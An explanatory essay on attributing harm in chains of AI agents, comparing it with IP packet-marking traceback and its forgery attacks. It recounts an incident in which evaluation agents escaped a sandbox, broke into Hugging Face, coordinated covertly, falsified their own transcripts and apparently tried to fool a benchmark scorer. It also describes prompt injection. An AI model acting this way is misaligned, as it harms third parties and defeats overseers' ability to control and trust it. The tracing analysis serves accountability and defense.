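# Tracing harm to a specific agent or operator in chains of AI systems

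## Which agent did it, and who was running it

An AI agent acts on someone's behalf. It consists of a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment system, and to a control loop, a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the action it picks and feeds back the result. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and holds the account it runs on. Most operators of capable agents rent the model from a vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which hosts the model and logs every call to it by account.

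Agents also pass work to one another. One agent reads some web pages and writes a summary, another turns the summary into an order, and a third carries out the order. The three may belong to different companies. Such a sequence is called a chain, and each passage of a message through an agent is called a hop. The term comes from computer networking, where a hop is a passage through a router, a machine that forwards packets of data across the Internet.

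When a chain of AI systems causes harm, the agent whose action people notice is often not the one that started the problem. Tracing means working back from the damage to the agents that handled the message, the people running them, and the behaviour that led to the harm. The Internet had a similar problem long before AI agents existed, because a sender can forge the return address on a packet. One proposed remedy was to have routers mark the packets they forward.

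### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a company wants to buy equipment from a supplier, and agents handle the purchase.

1. The buyer runs two research agents, R1 and R2. Both read the same web page, on which a fraudster has planted false bank details for the supplier. Each writes a summary that includes them.
2. An outside accounting firm runs an accounts agent, A, which receives both summaries. A's job includes checking any change in a supplier's bank details. It does not check. It rewrites the two summaries as one payment order.
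3. A payment company runs a payment agent, P, which has no duty to check bank details. P sends 40,000 dollars to the account in the order, and the account is the fraudster's.

"Who did it?" runs together several questions that need different evidence and have different answers.

Path tracing means finding which agents handled the message, and in what order. Here, R1 and R2 handled it in parallel, followed by A and then P. A format that stores only a single line of hops cannot record both branches that merge at A. The path also starts at a web page, which is not an agent, so a trace that lists only agents stops one step short of the source.

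Account tracing means finding the operator's account behind an agent observed only from outside. R1 and R2 lead to the buyer, A to the accounting firm and P to the payment company. The buyer presumably knows its own contractors, but the unpaid supplier may know none of this. Even a complete and correct trace identifies only these three parties. It misses the fraudster who planted the details, because the fraudster ran no agent in the chain and held no account with any vendor.

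Causal attribution means finding whose behaviour made the difference to the outcome. The obvious test is to change one agent's behaviour, hold the others fixed, and see whether the payment still goes through, but this can miss agents that make a difference only jointly. If A would have written the same order from one summary alone, removing the bank details from just one of R1's and R2's summaries doesn't stop the payment, because the other still contains them. The payment stops if the details are removed from both, if A checks, or if P refuses. The test therefore identifies A and P as making a difference, but not R1 or R2, even though the false details reached A only through those two. How to share out responsibility among agents like R1 and R2 is a hard problem in its own right.

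This test gives the same result for A and P, but most people would treat them differently because A had the job of checking and P did not. That fact is in a contract, or in the instructions the accounting firm gave its agent, and tracing messages will not reveal it. Fault is therefore a fourth question. It depends on who owed what to whom, what each party knew or should have known, and how the law treats those facts, and it falls on people and organisations. The accounting firm is the obvious candidate after the fraudster. One could also argue about whether a buyer is at fault for letting its agents take bank details from the open web.

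Tracing supplies facts to that argument if the records are good enough. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, separate the questions of what happened, whether the system followed its policy, and who was responsible. They prove that if a rule depends on some field, and no relevant step in the log contains that field, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent kept the rule. If A's log has no entry for "confirmed with the supplier", an auditor cannot tell a skipped check from an unrecorded one, however many other events the log holds.

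### Why chains of agents are hard to trace

A router passes on a packet almost unchanged, so an investigator can recognise the same packet in two places. Agents usually rewrite what they receive. R1 turns a web page into a summary, A turns two summaries into an order, and P turns the order into a call to a bank's payment interface. By then the account number may be the only string left from the fraudster's page, and it is still there because agents have to copy bank details exactly. If the page had instead made a false claim about the supplier's reliability, no two messages in the chain might have shared a sentence.

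Inputs also merge. When A writes its order, its context (all the text the model receives on that call) holds both summaries, the buyer's request and A's own instructions, and the model computes its output from all of it. A perfect log of that context proves that A had R1's summary available, but not that A used it. Nian and colleagues note that agent logs generally have this gap, since an auditor can read what each step did but has to infer which earlier steps it relied on.

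Even good records are of limited use when different companies hold them. In the payment example, the buyer has the logs of R1 and R2, the accounting firm has A's, the payment company has P's, and one or more vendors have the model calls. P's log would show an order from the accounting firm but no sign of the research agents behind it. The split is sharper still between victim and vendor, and *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) calls it the observability gap. The victim, or an authority acting for the victim, sees the agent's outward acts: its messages, its source accounts and its network traffic. The vendor sees the text that goes into and comes out of the model, with a time, a session and an account. It does not see what the agent then did with its tools, or how the operator's own software altered the text before the call. So neither side alone can tell which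 of the vendor's many accounts was behind the act. The paper proposes planting canaries, distinctive content that the agent will read and the vendor can then search for.

Investigators can already trace an offence to an operator by combining platform records, payment records and court orders. Chocron and colleagues complain that each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations, while agents can generate incidents much faster than investigators can trace them. They do not claim that agents are more anonymous than people.

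An agent can also stop serving its operator without the operator noticing. A language model takes in its instructions and the content it is working on as one stream of text, so a sentence on a web page can redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that meets an injected instruction and begins sending out data. The owner of the data sees the loss, but the account behind the agent belongs to somebody who never wanted it. In the payment example, the page held only false data, and R1 and R2 did their ordinary work on it. The fraudster could also have planted an instruction to report the new details as already confirmed. The account trace would be the same, but the case against A would be weaker, since A would have had some reason to think the check was done.

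### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, published *Security incident disclosure* on July 16, 2026. The disclosure reports that an autonomous agent system broke into part of the company's production infrastructure and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, caught the intrusion. The company used a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to work out a timeline and map the credentials the attacker had touched. It had not identified the attacker, and it could not say which model powered the agents, or even whether it was a vendor's model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company reported the matter to law enforcement.

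The agents were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores an agent on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it kept the agents in a sandbox meant to have no internet access. The agents could reach an internal store of software packages called Artifactory, and on July 8 they exploited a flaw in it to get onto the public internet. The next day they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service, was running without a login, and used it as their base.

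Early on July 11, a dataset file that one agent had crafted caused a Hugging Face server to return its internal configuration, including credentials. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face machines. Before the intrusion ended on July 13, they gained administrator-level access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI did not at first connect the breach with itself. On July 17, after reading the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about odd activity around Artifactory. OpenAI writes that this activity was not part of the chain of events that had led to Hugging Face. It began looking because its agents had misbehaved again, six days after the attack ended.

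The investigators then found Hugging Face credentials in an account that the agents had used as a staging area on an outside storage platform. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own incident, and that its investigation had also turned up OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same storage account. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had carried out the intrusion.

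So the link rested on a pair of credentials, a hostname and a storage account that happened to be in both companies' records, though nobody had put them there for tracing. The hostname is a little puzzling, because it belonged to OpenAI and was somewhere in Hugging Face's evidence by July 20, yet the disclosure four days earlier named no operator. This case was also easier than most because OpenAI was both vendor and operator, so one company held the model logs, ran the sandbox and could stop the runs. In the payment example, those powers are divided among three operators and their vendors.

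Tracing the path took longer than tracing the account. On July 27 Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs the agents had left on the outside machine they used as a base, and matched them against its own platform's logs. Its staff were lucky to retrieve the agents' logs while fighting off the intrusion, and they did not recover everything.

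In September, outside researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, after decoding more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from the links of a public link-shortening service. Hugging Face recognised the code and knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it had not known about this list of links. Three of the researchers took up the subject because they learned on September 11 that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their start-up's product in June. Some companies had evidence of what the agents did without knowing it.

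Which agent did it is harder to say. The summary of Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", in the singular. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined transcripts and messages at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures are uncertain because METR had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and some of the attacking agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Tracing the attack to OpenAI still leaves roughly 700 agents that could have caused the harm.

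OpenAI attributes the main line of the intrusion to one agent running an internal research model. But a separate agent running a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced one of the same exploits and ran code on another Hugging Face server. This looks much like the case of R1 and R2, since stopping either agent would still have left Hugging Face with an intruder. It may not be quite the same, because the agents shared techniques and stolen credentials, and the second might have failed without the first. An agent can also have influence without accessing the victim's systems. METR describes one coordinating agent that handed out hundreds of assignments, many of which the recipients divided up and passed on. Of 30 agent runs that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it.

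The two sides' evidence supports different accounts of the agents' goal. From the outside, Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believes there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. That may well be right, but an operator can be responsible for harm it never intended. Schneier asked in August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that had escaped from its lab. The events of June 27 are relevant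 to his question. OpenAI's responders followed up an alert that day about one of its research systems scanning others for open ports, and tied it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This account comes from OpenAI's own report, and Hugging Face could not have learned it from any trace of the attack.

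## How routers can stamp a path onto packets

Every packet that crosses the Internet has the sender's and recipient's addresses in its header. Routers use the recipient's address to forward it. The sending computer fills in its own address, and the protocol doesn't check it, so an attacker can put in a false one. Replies then go to the wrong place, but a flooding attack doesn't need replies. The attacker sends a server more packets than the server or its connection can handle, and legitimate users can't get through. This is a denial-of-service attack, or a distributed denial-of-service attack if many machines take part. The victim receives thousands of packets and can't tell from the sender addresses where they came from.

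Around 2000, a victim who wanted to trace attack packets to their source usually had to start by phoning the network operator. The operator would set a filter on the nearest router to see which neighbouring router was delivering the packets, then repeat the check there. At the edge of its own network, it had to ask the next company to continue. In *Network Support for IP Traceback*, Savage, Wetherall and colleagues (2001) point out that this works only while the attack lasts, and that the other companies' staff often have no financial reason to help. They proposed that routers mark the packets they forward with small pieces of information about the path. The victim could then work out the path from the packets alone, even after the attack. They had presented a first version at a conference in 2000 as *Practical Network Support for IP Traceback*.

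### From a full list to a single link

The simplest algorithm is node append. Every router adds its address to the end of the packet, so a single packet gives the victim the whole path in order. An address takes 32 bits in IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that these schemes were designed for, so a path of 15 routers would add 60 bytes. That isn't much, but routers would have to lengthen packets while forwarding them at high speed, and a packet already at the maximum size has no room for more addresses. Reserving space in the packet doesn't solve this, because the attacker can fill the space with false addresses before sending it.

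Node sampling keeps the packet the same length by reserving room for just one address. Each router overwrites that address with its own with probability p, and otherwise leaves it alone. A packet now arrives with one address at most, but different packets arrive with different ones. The address of a router d hops away gets through only if that router writes it and the d − 1 nearer routers all leave it alone, which has probability

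p(1 − p)^(d−1).

The farther a router is from the victim, the less often its address arrives in a packet. The victim can therefore count how often each address appears and rank the routers from nearest (most frequent) to farthest (least frequent).

However, the attacker can write a false address into every packet. The false address reaches the victim if no router overwrites it, which has probability (1 − p)^d. The farthest router's address reaches the victim with probability p(1 − p)^(d−1). The false address is rarer than this, and so ranks behind all the real ones, only if p is greater than one half. With a small p such as 1/25, more than half of the packets on a 15-hop path would arrive with the false address.

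But a large p makes distant routers very hard to detect. At 15 hops and p = 0.51, the victim needs more than 42,000 packets on average to get one sample from the farthest router. Savage and colleagues calculate that getting the order right with 95% certainty takes over seven times as many. With several attackers, two routers on different branches can also be the same distance from the victim, and the counts do not show which branch each is on.

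Edge sampling fixes both problems by recording a link between two routers and its distance from the victim. The packet has fields for a start address, an end address and a distance. With probability p, a router writes its address into the start field and sets the distance to 0. Otherwise, if the distance is already 0, the previous router has just marked the packet, so the current router writes its own address into the end field. Any router that doesn't start a new mark then adds 1 to the distance.

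Suppose attack packets pass through routers X, Y and Z in that order. X starts a mark on one packet, and Y and Z do not start new ones. X writes its address and a distance of 0. Y sees the 0, adds its own address as the end of the link and raises the distance to 1. Z raises it to 2. The victim learns that the packet crossed a link from X to Y, and that X is two hops before the router nearest the victim. Other packets arrive with the link from Y to Z, or with Z alone, and the victim combines them to reconstruct the path. Routers that do not run the scheme leave the fields unchanged, so the recorded links skip over them.

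The compulsory addition also limits forgery. Any distance the attacker writes grows by the length of the path before the packet arrives, so a lone attacker can't fake a link between itself and the victim. The counter has to stop at its maximum, or the attacker could make it wrap round to zero. The attacker can still invent links beyond its own position, which limits how far back a victim can trust a trace. Since the victim no longer relies on counts, p can be small. The victim can also trace several attackers, at least in principle, because the links show how the branches fit together.

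### How many packets the victim needs

The wait for a complete path is a version of the coupon collector's problem. Someone buys packages that each contain one of d kinds of coupon, all equally likely, and wants the full set. If j kinds are still missing, the next package contains one of them with probability j/d, so the next new coupon takes d/j packages on average. Adding these waits from j = d down to j = 1 gives

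d(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d) ≈ d(ln d + 0.577),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is Euler's constant.

For the victim of a flood, the coupons are the d links on the path. Some packets carry no mark, though, and distant links turn up less often than near ones. Savage and colleagues deal with this by treating every link as if it were as rare as the farthest one, which arrives with probability p(1 − p)^(d−1). This can only make the wait look longer. As *A Concise Network-Centric Survey of IP Traceback Schemes* (2016) sets out, the coupon collector's total then has to be divided by dp(1 − p)^(d−1), the chance that a packet carries any link at all under this assumption. The d cancels. Leaving out Euler's constant, as Savage and colleagues do when they print the formula, the expected number of packets E(X) satisfies

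E(X) < ln(d) / (p(1 − p)^(d−1)).

The paper's calculation restores the constant, 0.577. For a path of ten hops and p = 1/10, the farthest link arrives in 0.1 × 0.9^9, or about 3.9%, of packets. The numerator is 2.303 + 0.577 = 2.88. Dividing it by that fraction of packets gives 74 packets, and the paper gives 75. Without the constant, the result would be 59.

A marking probability p of 1/d works best because it maximises the chance that a mark from the farthest link arrives. If p is lower, that link's router marks too few packets, and if p is higher, nearer routers overwrite too many of its marks. But a router forwards packets over paths of many lengths and can't tune p to each of them. Savage and colleagues chose p = 1/25 because few Internet paths were longer than 25 hops. They report that the ten-hop path then takes 108 packets. Their formula gives 104, and they probably got 108 by mistakenly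 using an exponent of 10 instead of 9. Either way, using a p meant for much longer paths requires only about 40% more packets than using p = 1/10.

The bound overestimates the average. In *The Time for Reconstructing the Attack Graph in DDoS Attacks*, Barak-Pelleg and Berend (2023) derive a more accurate formula for long paths, which gives about 56 packets for ten hops and p = 1/10. An exact calculation for the same case gives about 53.

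It leaves less room for error as a rule for when to stop collecting packets. After 75 packets, the victim would still be missing at least one link about one time in seven. Barak-Pelleg and Berend cite earlier work that found the same problem and added a safety margin. The farthest link is the most likely to be missing, and it is also the worst one to miss, because the path then shows no gap and just looks one router shorter than it is.

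### Squeezing 72 bits into 16

Two 32-bit addresses and an 8-bit distance take 72 bits, more than the IPv4 header has free, so Savage and colleagues reused the 16-bit identification field. When a packet is too large for a link, a router splits it into fragments that all keep the packet's identification number, so the recipient can reassemble them. Measurements at the time suggested that fewer than 0.25% of packets were fragments, so the field was rarely needed. Fitting the 72-bit mark into it took several steps.

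1. **Combine the addresses.** The exclusive-or (XOR) of two strings of bits has a 1 wherever they differ. XORing the result with either string gives back the other. Routers therefore send the XOR of a link's two addresses, which takes 32 bits instead of 64. The nearest router's address arrives uncombined, so the victim can use it to recover the second router's address, use that to recover the third, and continue outwards.
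2. **Add a check.** Each router interleaves its address with a 32-bit hash, a number that a publicly known function computes from the address. This brings the length back up to 64 bits.
3. **Cut it up.** The router divides the 64 bits into eight pieces of 8 bits and writes one of them, picked at random, into the packet. Three more bits give the position of the piece, and five give the distance, which allows for paths of up to 31 hops. That makes 16.

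The victim now has to collect eight pieces for every link. With k pieces, the same argument gives a bound of k ln(kd) / (p(1 − p)^(d−1)). For ten hops, eight pieces and p = 1/25, this is slightly under 1,300 packets, or about 1,430 with Euler's constant included. Savage and colleagues say that at most 2,150 packets are needed for 95% certainty. They also simulated 1,000 attacks along random paths for each path length. Most paths took between one and two thousand packets to reconstruct, and even the longest very likely took fewer than 4,000. Floods often send hundreds or thousands of packets a second, so the victim of a single attacker would have the path within seconds.

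Many attackers are a much bigger problem. The victim may then hold pieces from several routers at the same distance, with no label to show which pieces belong together. It has to try the combinations and keep those in which the hash matches the address. Ten attackers on entirely separate paths give ten candidates for each of the eight pieces, which makes 10^8 combinations at every distance and a billion over ten hops.

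The number of combinations grows with the eighth power of the number of attackers, and a wrong combination passes the check with probability 1 in 2^32, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. With ten attackers, the chance of no false link at a given distance is better than 97%. With a hundred, there would in the worst case be 10^16 combinations at each distance, and more than two million false links would pass. Cutting the mark into four pieces would greatly reduce the number of false links, but each piece would then need 16 bits and fill the whole field.

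Savage and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding has serious limitations even in moderate distributed attacks, and they point to better encodings that other groups were developing. In *FIT*, Yaar, Perrig and Song describe a marking scheme that needs only tens of packets. But in *Pi*, they calculate that any method that sends every router's full address through this field needs at least 30 packets for an average path of about 15 hops, because each address is 32 bits long and each packet can carry only 16 bits.

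The encoding also disrupts some ordinary traffic. If routers write different marks into fragments of the same packet, the recipient can't reassemble it. Savage and colleagues suggest sometimes replacing a fragment with a message that contains a complete link, but the recipient then loses that fragment. If routers split a packet after marking it and a fragment goes missing, the recipient may join the rest to part of a later packet with the same number. Forbidding routers to split marked packets would prevent this, but deliveries would fail on the few routes that need splitting.

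Marking also conflicts with IPsec, a set of protocols for securing Internet traffic. One IPsec option protects the identification field cryptographically, so the recipient discards any packet in which a router has changed that field. IPv6, the successor to IPv4, has no such field in its basic header. In 2013 an Internet standard, Touch's *Updated Specification of the IPv4 ID Field*, specified that the field "MUST NOT be used for purposes other than fragmentation and reassembly". Savage and colleagues had described their encoding as only one of many options, and edge sampling itself would work in any field with enough room.

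### Separate messages and entry marks

Routers can also leave the packets alone and send the path information separately. *ICMP Traceback Messages* (Bellovin, Leech and Taylor, 2003), a draft that has since expired, proposes doing this with the protocol routers already use to report errors. For about one packet in 20,000, a router would send a message naming the link that the packet arrived or left by, with the time and as much of the packet as fits. If a packet crosses 20 routers, this adds about 0.1% to the traffic. The router would send half of these messages to the packet's destination and half to its stated source. Those sent to the source help when an attacker tricks innocent machines into replying to the victim, but in other attacks a forged source address sends them to the wrong place. The chance that a given router reports a given packet to the victim is therefore 1 in 40,000, and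 collecting a message from each of ten routers would take roughly 117,000 packets on average. *47th IETF* (NANOG, 2000), the notice for a March 2000 meeting on the idea, defends the low rate by pointing out that a flood by definition brings a lot of traffic.

Separate messages avoid the damage to fragments and the conflict with IPsec, but firewalls may block them, and they may take a different route from the packet they describe. Attackers can also send fake ones, so the draft adds cryptographic checks. Bellovin and colleagues say the scheme can only cope with attacks in which a relatively small number of sources send a significant amount of traffic. If a thousand machines each sent a little, routers would generate few messages about any one of them.

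Deterministic marking records only where a packet entered the network, not the path it took. *IP Traceback With Deterministic Packet Marking* (Belenky and Ansari, 2003) describes a scheme in which the first router marks every incoming packet and later routers leave the mark unchanged. The mark contains half the address of the connection the packet arrived on, plus a bit to show which half. The router picks the half at random because, if it alternated regularly, an attacker could send the victim only every other packet and so reveal only one half. The first router also overwrites anything the attacker has written into the marking field.

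The victim needs three packets on average to get both halves. After n packets, it has both with probability 1 − (1/2)^(n−1). That is 98.4% after seven packets and more than 99% after eight, although Belenky and Ansari say seven are enough to pass 99%. Edge sampling needs far more packets, a thousand or more, when it uses the same field. In the basic version, the victim matches the halves by the packets' source address, so an attacker who keeps changing that address can defeat it. Belenky and Ansari suggest adding hashes to the marks, which would take somewhat more packets.

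They argue that the entry point identifies an attacker as well as the full path does, and that network companies don't like to reveal their internal layout. In Yaar and colleagues' *Pi*, each router contributes a few bits to a fingerprint that is the same for every packet on the same path. The fingerprint doesn't identify any router, but a victim who recognises one attack packet can block later ones that carry it. Two paths can share a fingerprint by accident, in which case the victim would also block some innocent traffic. Blocking is often the more urgent need for a server under attack, but it does little to help an investigator find the attacker.

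### From floods to single messages

Sampling works because a flood sends thousands of packets along much the same path, so the victim can piece the path together from links recorded in different packets. Savage and colleagues list this among their assumptions. They say it might fail for the "ping of death", an attack that could disable a machine with a single packet, although even then the attacker has to send more packets to keep the machine down.

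A chain of agents can do its harm with one message, and the harm may be permanent. In the payment example, the accounts agent A sent one order and the payment agent P made one transfer. Take just the branch that runs from the research agent R1 through A to P, and let each agent apply edge sampling with p = 1/3, the best value for three hops. The bank that receives the transfer gets a single mark at most:

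| What the bank finds | Probability |
|---|---|
| P only | 9/27 (33%) |
| The link from A to P | 6/27 (22%) |
| The link from R1 to A | 4/27 (15%) |
| No mark | 8/27 (30%) |

The bank is twice as likely to find no mark as to find the link from R1, and it can't recover the whole path at any value of p. Merging makes this worse because, if A's order has room for only one mark, A can pass on at most one of the marks it received from R1 and R2. Packets don't merge as they pass through routers, so these schemes didn't have to handle merging.

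Sampling may still be useful for agents that do the same thing many times. If someone's agents send a million people the same fraudulent message through the same chain, this is much like a flood of packets. But a large number of messages isn't enough to make sampling work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took thousands of actions, but they got a server's credentials through a single dataset file. Samples from the other actions could show which agents were busy that weekend but miss the one that supplied the file.

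*AgentTracer* (2026) traces prompt injection attacks using logs of what the agent did. It connects the agent's tool calls, looks for those that depart from the user's request, and narrows the log down until only the attack chain is left. The investigator's problem is nearly the opposite of a flood victim's, because the log may well already contain the decisive step, and the investigator has to find it among many irrelevant ones.

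The reasons for sampling are also weaker for agents. Routers had 16 bits to spare and very little time for each packet. A message between agents can usually be longer, and adding an address takes far less time than generating the text. Node append took too much time and space for routers, but it is the obvious place to start for agents because it can trace a path from only one message. Agents would have to record every input to a merged message, and signing and storing the entries takes extra time and space.

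Deterministic marking could also work with one message if there were room for the whole address, but the main argument for it does not apply to chains of agents. Routers between the attacker and the victim normally just forward the packet, so an investigator who knows the entry point has little need to identify them. In the payment example, the entry points R1 and R2 only repeated what they had read. The agent that failed to do its job was A, in the middle of the chain, and a mark made at the entry point would not identify it.

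## How marks are forged, and how far a trace can be trusted

Edge sampling leaves many packets unmarked. If each router marks a packet with probability p, the share that crosses d routers without a mark is (1 − p)^d. With p = 1/25, the value that Savage and colleagues chose, that share is about 66% on a ten-hop path. These packets reach the victim with whatever the sender wrote in the mark field, and if it looks like a router's mark, the victim can't tell the difference.

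### What the distance counter protects

Suppose again that attack packets pass through routers X, Y and Z in that order. The attacker writes the address of an innocent router, F, into the start field and sets the distance to 0. If X doesn't start a mark of its own, it treats the packet as one that the previous router has just marked. It follows the marking rules and completes the false link by adding its own address as the end and raising the distance to 1. Y and Z raise it to 3. The victim receives a link from F to X at distance 3, the same mark it would have received if F had marked and forwarded the packet.

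The attacker can't place F any nearer to the victim, because each router that leaves the mark in place adds 1 to the mark's distance. Savage and colleagues use the term "valid suffix" for the part of the path that an attacker can't forge. If the victim reconstructs the path F, X, Y, Z, the valid suffix is X, Y, Z, but the marks don't show where it begins.

If there are several attackers, only the part of the trace nearer than the closest attacker can be trusted. An attacker two hops away can forge marks for any distance of two hops or more, including marks that seem to belong to someone else's path.

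Savage and colleagues suggest some checks for invented routers. Real traffic doesn't normally enter a company's network and then come back out into an Internet provider's, so a trace that shows this is probably false at that point. The victim can also use ordinary network tools to test whether two routers named as neighbours are connected. But an attacker with a map of the network can pass both checks by naming real neighbours of X.

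### How many false origins an attacker can create

Park and Lee, in *On the Effectiveness of Probabilistic Packet Marking for IP Traceback*, work out how well a careful forger can hide. In their model, a router records the link by which a packet reached it, so a mark from the first router identifies the attacker's machine. To make m other machines look just as suspicious, the attacker spreads the forged marks evenly over false links from those machines to the first router.

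The true link arrives in a share p(1 − p)^(d−1) of the packets. The forged marks together arrive in a share (1 − p)^d. Each false link is as common as the true one if

m × p(1 − p)^(d−1) = (1 − p)^d.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)^(d−1) gives mp = 1 − p, and so

m = 1/p − 1.

With p = 1/25, m is 24, so the victim has 25 equally likely suspects. On a ten-hop path, each appears in about 2.8% of the packets. If the attacker named more machines, each false link would appear less often than the true one, and the victim could identify the true one by counting.

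A higher p reduces the number of false origins. At p = 1/2 there is only one. At p = 1 there are none, but the router nearest the victim then overwrites every other mark, and the victim learns nothing about the rest of the path. The victim needs at least one genuine mark from the first router. If the attacker sends N packets, the victim can expect one only if

N × p(1 − p)^(d−1) ≥ 1.

Liu, Lee and Chung (2007), in *Dynamic probabilistic packet marking for efficient IP traceback*, calculate how many packets this takes:

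| Marking probability p | False origins m | Packets needed at 10 hops | Packets needed at 25 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 24 | 37 | 67 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 26 | 126 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 38 | 1,059 |
| 0.35 | 1.86 | 138 | 88,311 |

Park and Lee treat this as a minimax problem. The victim chooses p to minimize m, and the attacker chooses the forged marks and the number of packets to maximize it. The attacker's best move is to send very few packets. The left side of the condition is largest at p = 1/d, so an attacker who sends just enough packets to satisfy it there leaves the victim no other choice of p. The number of false origins is then d − 1, and Park and Lee prove that it can't be higher if the victim chooses p well.

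But on a 25-hop path this means sending only about 67 packets, too few for a flood. If the attacker sends 1,000 packets, the victim can raise the marking probability p to almost 0.2, and if the attacker sends 100,000, to about 0.35. Park and Lee's main result follows from this: a victim can narrow a single attacker down to between two and five equally likely sites.

This result is too favourable to packet marking. Routers have to use one value of p for everybody, as Park and Lee acknowledge, so victims can't choose it. They suggest fixing p at a level that suits long paths and modest floods. If routers use 1/25 instead, the attacker gets 24 false origins on a path of any length, which is well above d − 1 on a ten-hop path. The sampling condition is also very weak. When the expected number of genuine marks from the first router is one, the victim receives none about 37% of the time, and one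 or two marks are too few to compare frequencies.

Spreading the attack over many machines makes tracing harder still. Suppose the 100,000 packets come from 100 machines, each 25 hops away and each sending 1,000. The victim can no longer use p = 0.35, because it would probably never see a genuine mark from the first router on most of the paths. With p lowered to slightly under 0.2, each machine can create four false origins, for a total of about 400, compared with fewer than two for the single machine. Someone who wants to stop the flood has to sort through all of them, but an investigator who needs to find only one of the machines, perhaps because it holds traces of the person controlling it, has a much easier job.

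Liu and colleagues propose to eliminate unmarked packets by varying p along the path. The router i hops from the sender marks with probability 1/i, so the first router marks every packet and overwrites any mark the attacker put there. The first router's mark survives the second router with probability 1/2, the third with probability 2/3, and so on, so it reaches the end of the path with probability 1/d. Every other router's mark also arrives with probability 1/d.

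A router estimates its place on the path from the packet's time-to-live field, a counter that each router lowers by 1. Senders usually start it at one of a few standard values, so a packet that arrives with 47 probably started at 64 and has travelled 17 hops. However, the sender controls this field too. A packet that starts at 44 looks as if it has already crossed 20 routers, and it then crosses ten real ones unmarked with probability 20/30, or 67%, about the same as with a fixed p of 1/25.

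### Forging marks cheaply

Park and Lee's attacker has to know which machines could plausibly connect to the first router. Random marks don't require this knowledge, and they work well against the compressed encoding, which cuts each mark into eight pieces of 8 bits. At any given distance there are only 8 × 256 = 2,048 possible pieces. If an attacker ten hops away fills in the pieces at random, always with a starting distance of 0, the victim receives all 2,048 after about 25,000 packets. The victim can then assemble any address with a matching hash, so all 4.3 billion possible addresses look like neighbours of the first router.

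Some attackers will send false marks by accident. Waldvogel points out in *GOSSIB vs. IP Traceback Rumors* that ordinary network software often counts through all the values of the identification field, which the encoding uses for its marks. He adds that a victim can deal with this by discarding pieces that arrive too rarely. In the example with random marks, each false piece appears in about 0.03% of packets, while each genuine piece from the farthest router appears in about 0.35%. Counting is less reliable when many machines attack at different rates, because the victim can't tell which packets came from which machine and so doesn't know what frequency to expect.

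Waldvogel then describes an attack designed to get past this filter. He looks for pairs of addresses that differ in only one 4-bit digit and whose hashes differ only in the same place. The two marks then share seven of their eight pieces. An attacker can plant two false links with nine different pieces, or 4.5 per link, whereas a router needs eight to report one true link. A computer search found 933 such pairs, and about 907,000 pairs that differ in two places. Some larger groups let an attacker plant up to 17 false links with shared pieces.

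With p = 1/25 and ten hops, an attacker can make about 192 false pieces as common as the genuine ones, enough for 24 false links at eight pieces per link. Park and Lee's analysis gives the same number of false links. Waldvogel's pairs raise that number to 42. The attacker still can't put a false link nearer to the victim than the first marking router, so a victim of a single attacker can usually find the right Internet provider. With many attackers, the victim has to find and stop the closest ones before it can trust the trace to those farther away. Waldvogel recommends packet marking only if providers can neither block false source addresses nor adopt a better way of tracing packets.

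### What cryptographic keys prove

An attacker who captures a router can do more damage than an ordinary sender, because the router can forge marks from all the routers behind it at the frequencies the victim expects. Song and Perrig (2001), in *Advanced and Authenticated Marking Schemes for IP Traceback*, try to prevent this with message authentication codes. Each code is a short string calculated from a message and a secret key, so anyone without the key can only guess it. They rejected digital signatures because a typical signature took up 128 bytes and a computer of the time could make only about 100 a second, compared with about 300,000 authentication codes.

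In their scheme, a router calculates the code from its own address and some information about the packet. The victim needs the key to check it, but a router can't share a separate key with every possible victim. Song and Perrig solve this by releasing keys after use:

1. The router picks a random key and applies a one-way function to it many times. This function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and each result is another key.
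2. The router signs and publishes the last key it calculated, then uses the others in reverse order, one for each interval of perhaps ten seconds.
3. A few intervals after it stops using a key, the router publishes it. Anyone can apply the one-way function to confirm that the key belongs to the chain, but can't calculate the next one.

Forgers learn each key too late to use it, because the victim has noted when each packet arrived. The clocks only have to agree to within a few seconds.

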